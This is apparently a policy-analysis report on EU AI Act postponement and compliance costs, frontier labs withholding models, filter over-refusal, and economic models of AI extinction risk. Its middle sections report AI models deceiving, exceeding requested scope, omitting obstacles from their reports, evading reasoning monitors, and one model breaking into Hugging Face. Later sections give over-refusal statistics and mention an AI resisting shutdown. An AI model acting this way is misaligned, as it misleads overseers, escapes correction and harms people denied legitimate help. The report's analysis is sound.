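The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, since December 2026, apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk systems are legal but heavily regulated. The next level includes chatbots, which must tell people that they are talking to a machine. The Act adds no rules for the lowest level, which includes spam filters and covers most AI used in the EU.

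A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a surgical robot or a lift. It is also high-risk if its use is on a list of sensitive ones, which includes sorting job applications, scoring exams, judging creditworthiness and examining visa applications. The same language model could therefore be subject to all of these duties when it ranks job applicants but none of them when it summarises meetings. A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk, but the company must document why and register the system.

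Most of the work falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A company selling software that ranks job applicants would have to assess the risks, check its training data for bias, keep logs, write technical documentation and instructions, and design the product so a person can oversee it. It would also need a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 16* lists the final steps before sale: a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act, a signed declaration, a CE mark and registration. After the sale, the provider must keep monitoring the product and report serious incidents.

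For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Only biometric systems on the list can require an outside assessor. According to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, public authorities that use high-risk systems, and firms that use them to judge creditworthiness or price insurance, must first do their own assessment of how the systems would affect people's fundamental rights.

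Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If a model poses "systemic risks", its developer must also assess and reduce them. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. The postponement did not delay any of these duties.

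### Sixteen more months

The Commission proposed the change in November 2025 as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. It wanted the high-risk duties to start once it had confirmed that technical standards were ready, or by final deadlines if they were not. Parliament and the member states preferred certainty and made those deadlines the fixed start dates.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
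|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Regulatory sandbox in each country | August 2026 | August 2027 |

The missing standards were the strongest reason for delay. The Act requires, for example, an appropriate level of accuracy, and a standard would turn that into tests a company can run. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. Without one, it has to guess what a regulator will accept. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing since updated, reports that they missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August. The first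 standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, more than two months after the duties should have started.

EU legislators gave a related reason in the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies, and keeping the original date risked a significant rise in costs. Fear of falling behind economically also played a part. In a statement reproduced in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council traced the changes to two reports on European competitiveness by former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi.

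Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported that the conservative ECR group planned to abstain because it wanted more simplification, while the Greens and The Left thought the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act at all.

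Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticised the law from the other direction. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, and argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. That seems a little harsh. The law also lets all small and medium-sized firms use a simpler quality management system, which only the smallest could use before. It narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only makes a product more convenient, and it moves machinery to separate rules. But the core duties for systems such as hiring software are unchanged.

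### How 17% became €31 billion

The best-known estimates of what the Act would cost come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) carried out for the Commission before it published its proposal. They assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop, listed the tasks that five planned requirements would create, and estimated how long each task would take.

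| Cost for one system | € per year |
|---|---|
| 343 hours of staff time at €32 an hour | 10,977 |
| A fifth of an additional employee | 12,800 |
| Security testing | 5,000 |
| Additional data | 500 |
| **Total** | **29,277** |

The total is 17% of €170,000, but the total is a yearly cost and the €170,000 is a one-off development cost. A company that sold the system for five years could therefore pay much more than 17%, although some tasks would get quicker with practice. The wage is also doubtful, because most experts at the study's workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists.

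In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply from CEPS, the research institute that led the original study, suggests that the critics had multiplied the 17% by all expected AI investment. The arithmetic supports this, since the study's higher forecast for EU investment from 2021 to 2025 totals about €182 billion, and 17% of that is €31 billion.

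But the high-risk duties apply to only some AI systems. Renda and colleagues assumed 10%, and the Commission expected 5% to 15%. Many companies would also do part of the work without a law, because they don't want to sell inaccurate products. Adjusting for both gives a far smaller cost estimate.

| EU cost, 2021–25, using the same investment forecast | € billion |
|---|---|
| All AI systems, with no credit for existing practice | 31 |
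| Only the 10% assumed to be high-risk | 3.1 |
| After subtracting work that firms would do anyway | 2.4 |
| After adding the cost of certification | 4.4 |

The lower figures are closer to what the Act requires, but they assume that 10% of AI systems are high-risk. If those systems cost more to build than others, they could account for well over 10% of spending. The critics also counted whole sectors such as education and finance as high-risk, which they estimated at about 35% of the economy. CEPS rightly objected that the Act covers particular uses within those sectors, such as a university's exam-scoring software but not its timetabling software.

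### The bill for a small firm

For an individual company, the quality management system matters more than the 17%. Renda and colleagues estimated that a firm without one would pay €193,000–330,050 to set one up and get one product through assessment, and then €71,400 a year, mostly for an employee to maintain the system. These estimates are based heavily on interviews with one expert at Philips, who described a firm of 100 people launching a medical device. Hiring an outside body to examine a single product would cost much less, €16,800–23,000, but experts from the medical device industry said this was not a realistic option for software.

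The Center for Data Innovation warned that a small business with up to 50 employees could pay up to €400,000 to comply with the AI Act. An EU official told Tech Monitor that this claim was false. CEPS thinks the Center added €330,000 and €71,400, which gives the correct total for a firm of 100 people. For a 50-person firm, Renda and colleagues had calculated €216,000–319,000 in the first year, or €159,000–202,000 if it already had a quality system to upgrade.

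In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Ben Mueller, who wrote the critical paper, defended counting the quality system. Commission staff replied that including it would be misleading, because most companies making AI already have one. That is probably fair for medical device manufacturers, but the Commission's own contractors wrote that small firms were less likely to have one and would face high initial costs. For a start-up that has never sold a regulated product, Mueller has the better argument.

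Both sides' figures for small firms include fees for outside assessors, which most providers of AI for the listed sensitive uses won't have to pay. Without those fees, the study's estimate for a 50-person firm with no quality system falls to about €156,000–231,000 in the first year. The simpler system that the omnibus allows should reduce it further. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece, puts the cost for a firm of the same size at €320,000–600,000, followed by up to €150,000 a year. It covers AI in regulated products, where outside assessment is more common, but even its lowest figure is slightly above the top of the 2021 range.

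Complying with the Act adds little to the cost of building a general-purpose model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the added cost at 0.07–1.34% of the investment needed to build one, even assuming San Francisco salaries, five people working full-time for three months and a failed first evaluation.

None of the 2021 estimates includes the cost of waiting for certification. Renda and colleagues acknowledged that companies would have to hold back products until they were certified, but did not estimate what this would cost. They also left out the cost of external legal advice. If a product would earn €1 million a year, a three-month wait for an assessor would cost its maker €250,000, more than many of the costs the two sides disputed. Customers would also go without the product's benefits during the wait.

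### Why AI products reached Europe late

Several well-known AI products arrived late in the EU. In three prominent cases, a law other than the AI Act caused the delay, although people often blame the Act.

| Product | US launch | EU launch | Law in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | GDPR (privacy) |
| Meta's assistant, Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | GDPR (privacy) |
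| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act (competition) |

Google planned to open Bard to Europeans in June 2023. Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises Google for the whole EU, said the company had not shown it an assessment of the privacy risks, and Google postponed the launch by about a month. Italy had relied on the same privacy law when it acted against ChatGPT that spring.

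Meta planned to train its models on public posts by adults in Europe, but paused the plan in June 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. It said that without this data it could offer Europeans only a second-rate assistant, so it held back the launch. When it released Meta AI in Europe in March 2025, Meta said it had not trained the underlying model on EU users' data. The delay was therefore partly a business decision, since Meta had chosen to withhold the kind of product it eventually released.

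Apple attributed its delay to the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest technology platforms open up to competitors' products. It said that complying could force it to weaken users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, took the announcement as an admission that the features would restrict competition. Apple's earlier release on the Mac supports the view that the competition law was responsible. Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on a Mac in October 2024, and the main difference was that the Act covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. iPhone owners lost less than the five-month delay suggests, because the version that reached Europe the following March was also the first to support French, German, Italian and Spanish.

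The AI Act was still a draft when Google postponed Bard, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began only after all three products had launched. Companies may have held back other products because they expected the Act to cause trouble, but the high-risk duties have never applied, so nobody can observe their effect yet. The three cases show that EU law can delay AI products by months, but postponing the AI Act would not have brought any of these three to Europe sooner.

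### What happened to apps under the GDPR

The best-known evidence on how a broad EU technology law affects new products also comes from privacy law. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

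They then built a model of the app market to estimate what users lost. Developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so when half as many people try, some potential hits are never made. The economists estimated that, in the long run, the GDPR reduced both app use and consumer surplus by about a third. Peltzman tried to measure the same type of loss for drugs, and both studies lack a large unaffected group for comparison, in this case because the GDPR applied to any app with European users. Google was also removing poor-quality apps in those years, which could explain some of the departures. The estimate also leaves out the value of the privacy that users gained.

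Even if the estimate is right, the AI Act should have a different effect. The GDPR applied to almost every app that handled personal data, including free ones made by hobbyists who might give up over a few days of paperwork. The high-risk duties cover a small share of AI systems, many of which are sold to employers, banks and hospitals that may pay more for a product with a CE mark. Products are also unlikely to leave the market in large numbers all at once, because a system already on the market when the duties begin can stay there without complying, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The fall in new apps is more relevant, because the cost per product is much higher under the AI Act and start-ups may avoid high-risk uses altogether. Some told Renda and colleagues that they might.

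### The case against postponing

Civil society groups replied that the delay leaves people unprotected and penalises companies that prepared on time. In November 2025, more than 100 organisations condemned the whole digital omnibus, including its changes to privacy law, as a historic retreat on digital rights.

The postponement most affects people assessed by AI systems, such as job applicants, borrowers and asylum seekers. Discrimination and privacy law still give them some protection, because they apply to decisions made with AI. But those laws mostly help people who suspect something went wrong, and an applicant rejected by a biased program usually gets no sign of the bias. The Act would have required the provider to check for bias before selling the program.

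The exemption for existing systems lengthens the delay. A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 can remain on sale unchanged for years, whereas under the original date it would have had to comply from the start. Under the original Act, systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030, but private employers' systems have no deadline. The exemption also gives companies a reason to leave an old system unchanged, since a major redesign would make all the duties apply, even if its purpose was to make the system fairer.

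At the rate in the 2021 study, a 100-person firm that had its quality system ready by August 2026 would spend about €95,000 maintaining it over the 16-month postponement, while competitors that had done nothing would spend nothing. The firm can recover some of that if customers prefer a product that already complies. The lasting harm may be that companies have less reason to prepare for the December 2027 deadline after seeing the EU postpone the previous one.

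However, the delay saves firms money. Renda and colleagues forecast total costs of €1.45 billion for the EU in 2025. At that rate, 16 months of delay would save up to €1.9 billion, or about €4 per EU resident, and less in practice because companies will still have to pay the set-up costs later. On these figures, keeping the original date would have been worthwhile if the duties had prevented more than €4 of harm per person. But without the missing standards, compliance would have cost more and the checks would have been less reliable. A delay that produces good standards could therefore be justified, but by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one.

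## Models that companies held back or gave only to selected partners

Developers also hold back their own models when no law requires it. The early precedent is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it published only a small version at first. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, 264 days after the announcement, according to Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

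While OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, it worked with outside researchers to study how convincing the model's text was, and built a program to detect it. In August two graduate students at Brown University made their own copy of the full model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which showed that withholding a model works only until somebody else builds one. When OpenAI released the original, it reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused the smaller versions, and no obvious wave of fake news followed. The delay therefore probably prevented little harm, but it also deprived people of little, because GPT-2 had few practical uses.

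### Mythos and the software repairs

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to organisations that build or maintain important software. Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation were among the first, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). The model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic wanted the software's owners to fix them before attackers had similar tools. The programme, Project Glasswing, began with about 50 partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June.

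Everyone else had to wait, including people with no interest in hacking. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, agreed with the restriction but pointed out that Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model. The public got a successor with filters, Fable 5, on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement. Until then, people could use Anthropic's Opus models, but these were much weaker for security work. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

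The partners used their head start mainly to search for software flaws. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws in them as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as estimated.

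Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a broader count of 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Even if maintainers had made all 75 fixes in the 45 days since the launch, at that pace they would need more than six years to fix the roughly 3,900 serious flaws that Anthropic expected its scan to have found. Anthropic thought the pace would rise because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. It had also probably missed some unannounced fixes.

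Companies fixed their own code faster than open-source maintainers did. In three weeks, business customers fixed over 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, so firms outside Glasswing could still make useful repairs without Mythos. Open-source maintainers were short of time, and letting more people search for flaws with Mythos would have added to the backlog of unfixed flaws unless those people also helped write the fixes.

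The partners' head start over attackers was probably short. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open-weight models matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held for Mythos Preview, attackers could have downloaded a comparable model between August and early November. That was enough time to fix many flaws, but users also have to install the fixes. The partners lost some of that time in June, when a US government order took Mythos 5, the next version, offline.

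### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI took a similar approach to GPT-6 Astra. In August it said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, so it expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). It began releasing the model to selected organisations on 3 September and planned to give paying customers access within days, but kept the strongest hacking functions for a small group of trusted testers (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)).

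On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back with them, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. A filter on dangerous subjects would do little about this, because the danger came from how the model behaved during ordinary work.

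When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, customers lost what people had expected to be a major improvement, especially on tasks the model handles without help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But customers had received GPT-6 Astra that same month, and GPT-6.1's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have launched, they waited 17 to 47 days longer for a better model.

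OpenAI used part of that time to have outsiders test GPT-6.2. The biosecurity group SecureBio had access from 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November. SecureBio found that an early version, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The versions with full safeguards had refused such requests throughout, so the change repaired a second layer of protection.

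Shelving GPT-6.1 seems to have avoided a decline in model behaviour without bringing much improvement. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, considers an unchanged score a bad sign, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

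Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but objects that a private company should not be the one to make that decision. The circumstances support his objection, because OpenAI already had a strong model on sale that was less than a month old and so gave up few sales by waiting. A company whose best product had fallen behind a competitor's would lose much more money by making the same decision, and nobody outside the company could require it to do so.

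### Keeping the strongest models inside

By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills (2026) reported this in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, after speaking to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates about release. One proposal was to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while some insiders wanted to stop training new ones.

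If AI companies kept their models for internal use, the public would lose direct access but still receive some of the results. For example, if a company's mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, anyone could read and use the published proof. A hospital or a small manufacturer with its own problem would get nothing unless the developer chose to work on it. Some people see a compromise in which companies sell products for fields such as science and keep the underlying model to themselves.

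The policy would also prevent less harm than it appears to, because a model withheld from customers, who then can't misuse it, can still misbehave inside the company. An unreleased OpenAI model was mainly responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security. The policy would give safety researchers more time only if the company did not use the model to build a stronger one in the meantime.

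### Why filters block so many legitimate requests

Most models are released to the public with filters that refuse dangerous requests. Even when these filters are accurate, most of the requests they block are legitimate. If 100 of every million requests are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest will stop 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones. About 98% of the blocked requests are legitimate because legitimate requests are so much more common.

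This can still be a good trade. If each wrongful refusal wastes $5 of someone's time, the 5,000 refusals cost $25,000. The filter is then worthwhile if the harmful requests it stops would have done more than about $263 of damage each, on average. A stricter filter is harder to justify, as these invented figures show:

| Filter | Harmful requests stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Extra legitimate requests blocked per extra harmful one stopped |
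|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (catches 80%, wrongly blocks 0.1%) | 80 | 1,000 | 12.5 |
| Medium (95%, 0.5%) | 95 | 5,000 | 267 |
| Strict (99%, 2%) | 99 | 20,000 | 3,750 |

Published error rates are scarce. In a 2025 paper, Anthropic reported that filters against weapons-related requests raised refusals in a sample of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, close to the 0.5% in the example. On the difficult command-line tasks that Hua cited, safety refusals affected a fifth of Fable 5's attempts. Both figures can be true because refusals may be concentrated in certain kinds of requests. If 10,000 of the million requests concern security or biology and all 5,000 wrongful refusals are among them, half of those requests are wrongly refused and no others are.

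That pattern would explain the complaints about Fable 5 refusing basic biology questions. Security researchers have a similar difficulty, because they often need to demonstrate an attack to prove a flaw is real. At launch, GPT-6 Astra would review code for weaknesses but would not write exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

The best-documented wrongful refusals came during the Hugging Face break-in. The company's response team wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. It first tried unnamed frontier models from commercial providers, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the job with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies. Commey notes that nobody measured how often the commercial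 models refused or how long an exemption would have taken. Hugging Face recommended that defenders keep a vetted model of their own as a fallback. It did not want providers to drop their safeguards.

### Access for verified users

Developers can reduce wrongful refusals by finding out who is asking. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals do legitimate work, such as testing a client's defences, without some of the usual filters. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards on its life sciences model. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can adjust the model's behaviour for users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

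In the example of a million requests, suppose that 4,000 of the 5,000 people wrongly blocked are security and biology professionals who could register, and that two of the 100 harmful requests come from people who pass verification dishonestly. Exempting verified users would cut wrongful refusals to 1,000, and the filter would stop 93 harmful requests instead of 95. That is a much better tradeoff than loosening the filter for everyone, unless those two requests are the most dangerous.

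Verification works less well for people without an employer to vouch for them, such as students and volunteer maintainers. It can also be too slow in an emergency. Commey suggests that providers approve incident responders in advance for an emergency mode, with separate workspaces, tamper-evident logs and a review afterwards.

### Whom does withholding delay?

A developer can limit access to verified users only while it runs the model itself. With an open-weight model, the developer has to decide whether to publish it at all, and Commey's paper models that choice mathematically. Withholding delays only people who cannot get something equally good elsewhere, so the paper distinguishes three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, can steal a model, build one or use a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include the many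 small organisations and volunteers who protect software.

Commey assumes that each group has a constant yearly rate, λ, of finding a substitute. The chance that a group still has none after t years is then e^(−λt), which gives the effect of releasing the model today:

**capability added by release after t years = usefulness to the group × e^(−λt)**

With the paper's illustrative rates, and a model equally useful to everyone, the results after one year are:

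| Group | Average time to find a substitute | Chance of having one if the developer withholds | Percentage points added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | Almost never find one | Near 0% | Near 100 |

In this case, sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, so withholding the model delays defenders more. If attackers took five years on average to find a substitute and defenders took eight months, withholding would delay attackers more, and release would add 82 points for attackers and 22 for defenders. Withholding can also hinder attackers more if the model is far more useful for attack than for defence, even if attackers find substitutes faster.

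The last row of the table matters most for policy. Release helps opportunistic attackers more than anyone else, so withholding a model can be right even when it does nothing to stop a foreign intelligence service. Anyone deciding whether to release a model therefore has to consider separately the number of opportunistic attackers, the damage they would do, and the permanent loss of control over the model. These harms have to be weighed against the extra defenders who would gain access and the other benefits of open models, such as privacy and lower prices. If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding is justified only by the other misuse and lasting losses it prevents.

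Commey also considers giving defenders the model first and publishing it later, as a open-weight version of Glasswing would. The head start succeeds only if defenders have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. With μ as the yearly rate at which defenders finish, and a head start of τ years:

**chance of success = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))**

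In the paper's baseline, defenders take about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and attackers take 1.05 years (λ = 0.95). A head start of 63 days, the gap between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, would succeed 33% of the time. A one-year head start would succeed 70% of the time, and an unlimited one only 72%, because after a year the attackers have usually found a substitute or the defenders have finished. If attackers needed only five and a half months, the middle of AISI's range, an unlimited head start would succeed 53% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide to Mythos, since Anthropic never published its weights and Fable 5's filters protected defenders for longer.

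Commey scored four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards scored best in 44% of the combinations, giving defenders a head start in 31%, keeping the model permanently under the developer's control in 18%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. Safeguards on open weights can be worth having even though experts can remove them, because they still deter casual misuse.

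Those percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the assumptions. Permanent control came out best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38% of those with the most. Its overall share rose from 18% to 32% when Commey allowed a wider range of values. How quickly attackers find substitutes, the paper's main subject, affected the results no more than the assumed benefits of access did. In almost every combination, Commey also assumed that open release brings larger general benefits than control, an assumption that favours publication.

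Commey's model leaves out some ways that withholding could fail or succeed. It treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, and it excludes both a single leak that supplies every attacker at once and the possibility that attackers learn from defenders' work. The main version also assumes that everyone can use a published AI model immediately. But the developer of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it, which a state can manage but a small hospital cannot. When Commey added such delays to the main version, immediate publication beat a head start only if defenders could put the AI model to use sooner than sophisticated attackers.

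No one has measured the rates needed to judge whether holding back a model does more good than harm, and the developer making the decision has its own reasons to prefer one answer. A company that sells access earns money by keeping its weights private, whether or not this protects anyone, while a company that wants to undercut a competitor may publish its weights too readily.

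## Calculations of how much risk the benefits of advanced AI could justify

Some researchers have tried to weigh the risk that a very advanced AI kills everyone against its potential benefits, such as making people many times richer or curing most diseases. Nobody has data on either the risk or the benefits, so the calculations cannot establish what society should do. They can help identify which assumptions lead to caution or haste.

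### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes everyone's consumption grow at a rate g but, each year it runs, has a probability d of causing human extinction. Society chooses how long to run it. When it stops, the danger ends and people keep the living standards they have reached.

Jones uses the value of a statistical life to compare wealth with survival. If preventing the death of a 40-year-old is worth $10 million and that person has 40 years left, a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the about $40,000 that the average American consumes in a year. If g is 10% and d is 1%, running the AI for another year raises future consumption by 10%, while the expected loss of life is equivalent to losing 6% of it, so the AI should keep running. If d is 2%, the loss rises to 12%, which exceeds the gain, so society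 should never switch the AI on.

A year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them. Eventually the AI is no longer worth its risk. Society should stop when

**value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = g ÷ d**

With g at 10% and d at 1%, that happens when the ratio has risen from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The ratio then rises slowly, and consumption has to grow about 55-fold, which takes 40 years. Humanity has a 67% chance of surviving those 40 years.

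Jones also tries a version in which extra money loses its value faster, so that each doubling adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before. Wellbeing then has a ceiling, and with his numbers the average American has already reached six-sevenths of it. Because there is little wellbeing left to gain, the AI should run for only 4.5 years, which raises consumption by 57% and creates a total extinction risk of 4%.

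His formulas also give results for other values of d:

| Yearly extinction risk | Years to run the AI (logarithmic) | Total extinction risk (logarithmic) | Years to run the AI (faster-diminishing) | Total extinction risk (faster-diminishing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 1.5% | 7 | 10% | 0.9 | 1% |
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The first row shows the strange result that, under logarithmic utility, halving the yearly danger raises the total risk society should accept from 33% to 50%. This happens because it becomes worth running the AI for another century, by which time consumption would be about a million times today's level. Few people would risk human extinction for that, which is a good reason to distrust logarithmic utility at such extremes. In the other version, the acceptable total risk never goes much above 5%, whatever the yearly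 danger.

Jones describes his values for d as "completely made up", and the table shows how much the results depend on them. In his model, society can make itself safe by switching off the AI, which might be impossible if copies had spread or the AI resisted. The model leaves out growth from other sources and any progress in making AI safer.

Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding both. An August 2025 update reported an error in the code that calculated how long society should pause. The code had returned a solution that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. After the correction, pausing was worthwhile in some cases. In models this sensitive, a programming mistake can change the recommendation as much as a disagreement about ethics can.

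### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly danger with a one-time risk. Society either keeps growing at 2% a year or adopts an AI that might kill everyone at once. He calculates the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| How fast extra money loses its value | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption | AI brings 10% growth and doubles lifespans |
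|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the lower two rows, even unlimited consumption justifies only a small risk, because people are already close to the ceiling. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because extra years don't lose value the way extra money does, and because years of life are also what extinction would take away. Jones assumes that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

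Most of the increase comes from longer lifespans. Jones counts distant years for less than near ones, so doubling lifespans makes a life worth about a third more. A 75% chance of that longer life has the same expected value as keeping one's current life. Longer life alone therefore justifies a risk of about 25%, and higher consumption adds a little.

If AI brings only wealth, more concern for the distant future makes society more cautious. In the middle row, with unlimited consumption, reducing the discount on the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%. But if AI also doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. Part of this increase comes from holding the birth rate constant, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster. In an example with a fixed number of births, Jones still gets an acceptable risk of 50%.

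These results depend on the assumption that lifespans would never double without the AI. If ordinary medicine would double them in a century, the AI would only bring that forward by 100 years. That would matter a great deal to people alive now, but it would be a small gain for a civilisation that might last thousands of years, and a poor reason to risk its whole future.

Jones also acknowledges that, in his model, a 10% chance of extinction is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same chance of dying. Many people think extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to recover. Counting that difference would lower all the limits in the table.

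### Learning before the riskiest sectors adopt AI

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how fast society should adopt a technology that spreads through many sectors and might turn out to be open to serious misuse. In their model, society learns over time whether the danger is real, but some of the damage is irreversible because a sector that has reorganised around AI cannot easily go back. They find that adoption should be gradual, slow at first and then faster.

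An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is open to serious misuse, and that if it is, an attack has a 50% chance of happening in any given year. After one year without an attack, the chance that AI is open to serious misuse falls to 11%, and after three it falls to 3%. In this example, an attack harms only the sectors that are using AI at the time.

| Sector | Yearly gain from AI ($ billion) | Damage from an attack ($ billion) | Expected damage in the first year | After one quiet year | After three quiet years |
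|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 5 | 15 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Bank lending | 10 | 150 | 15 | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Power grids | 10 | 500 | 50 | 28 | 7.6 |

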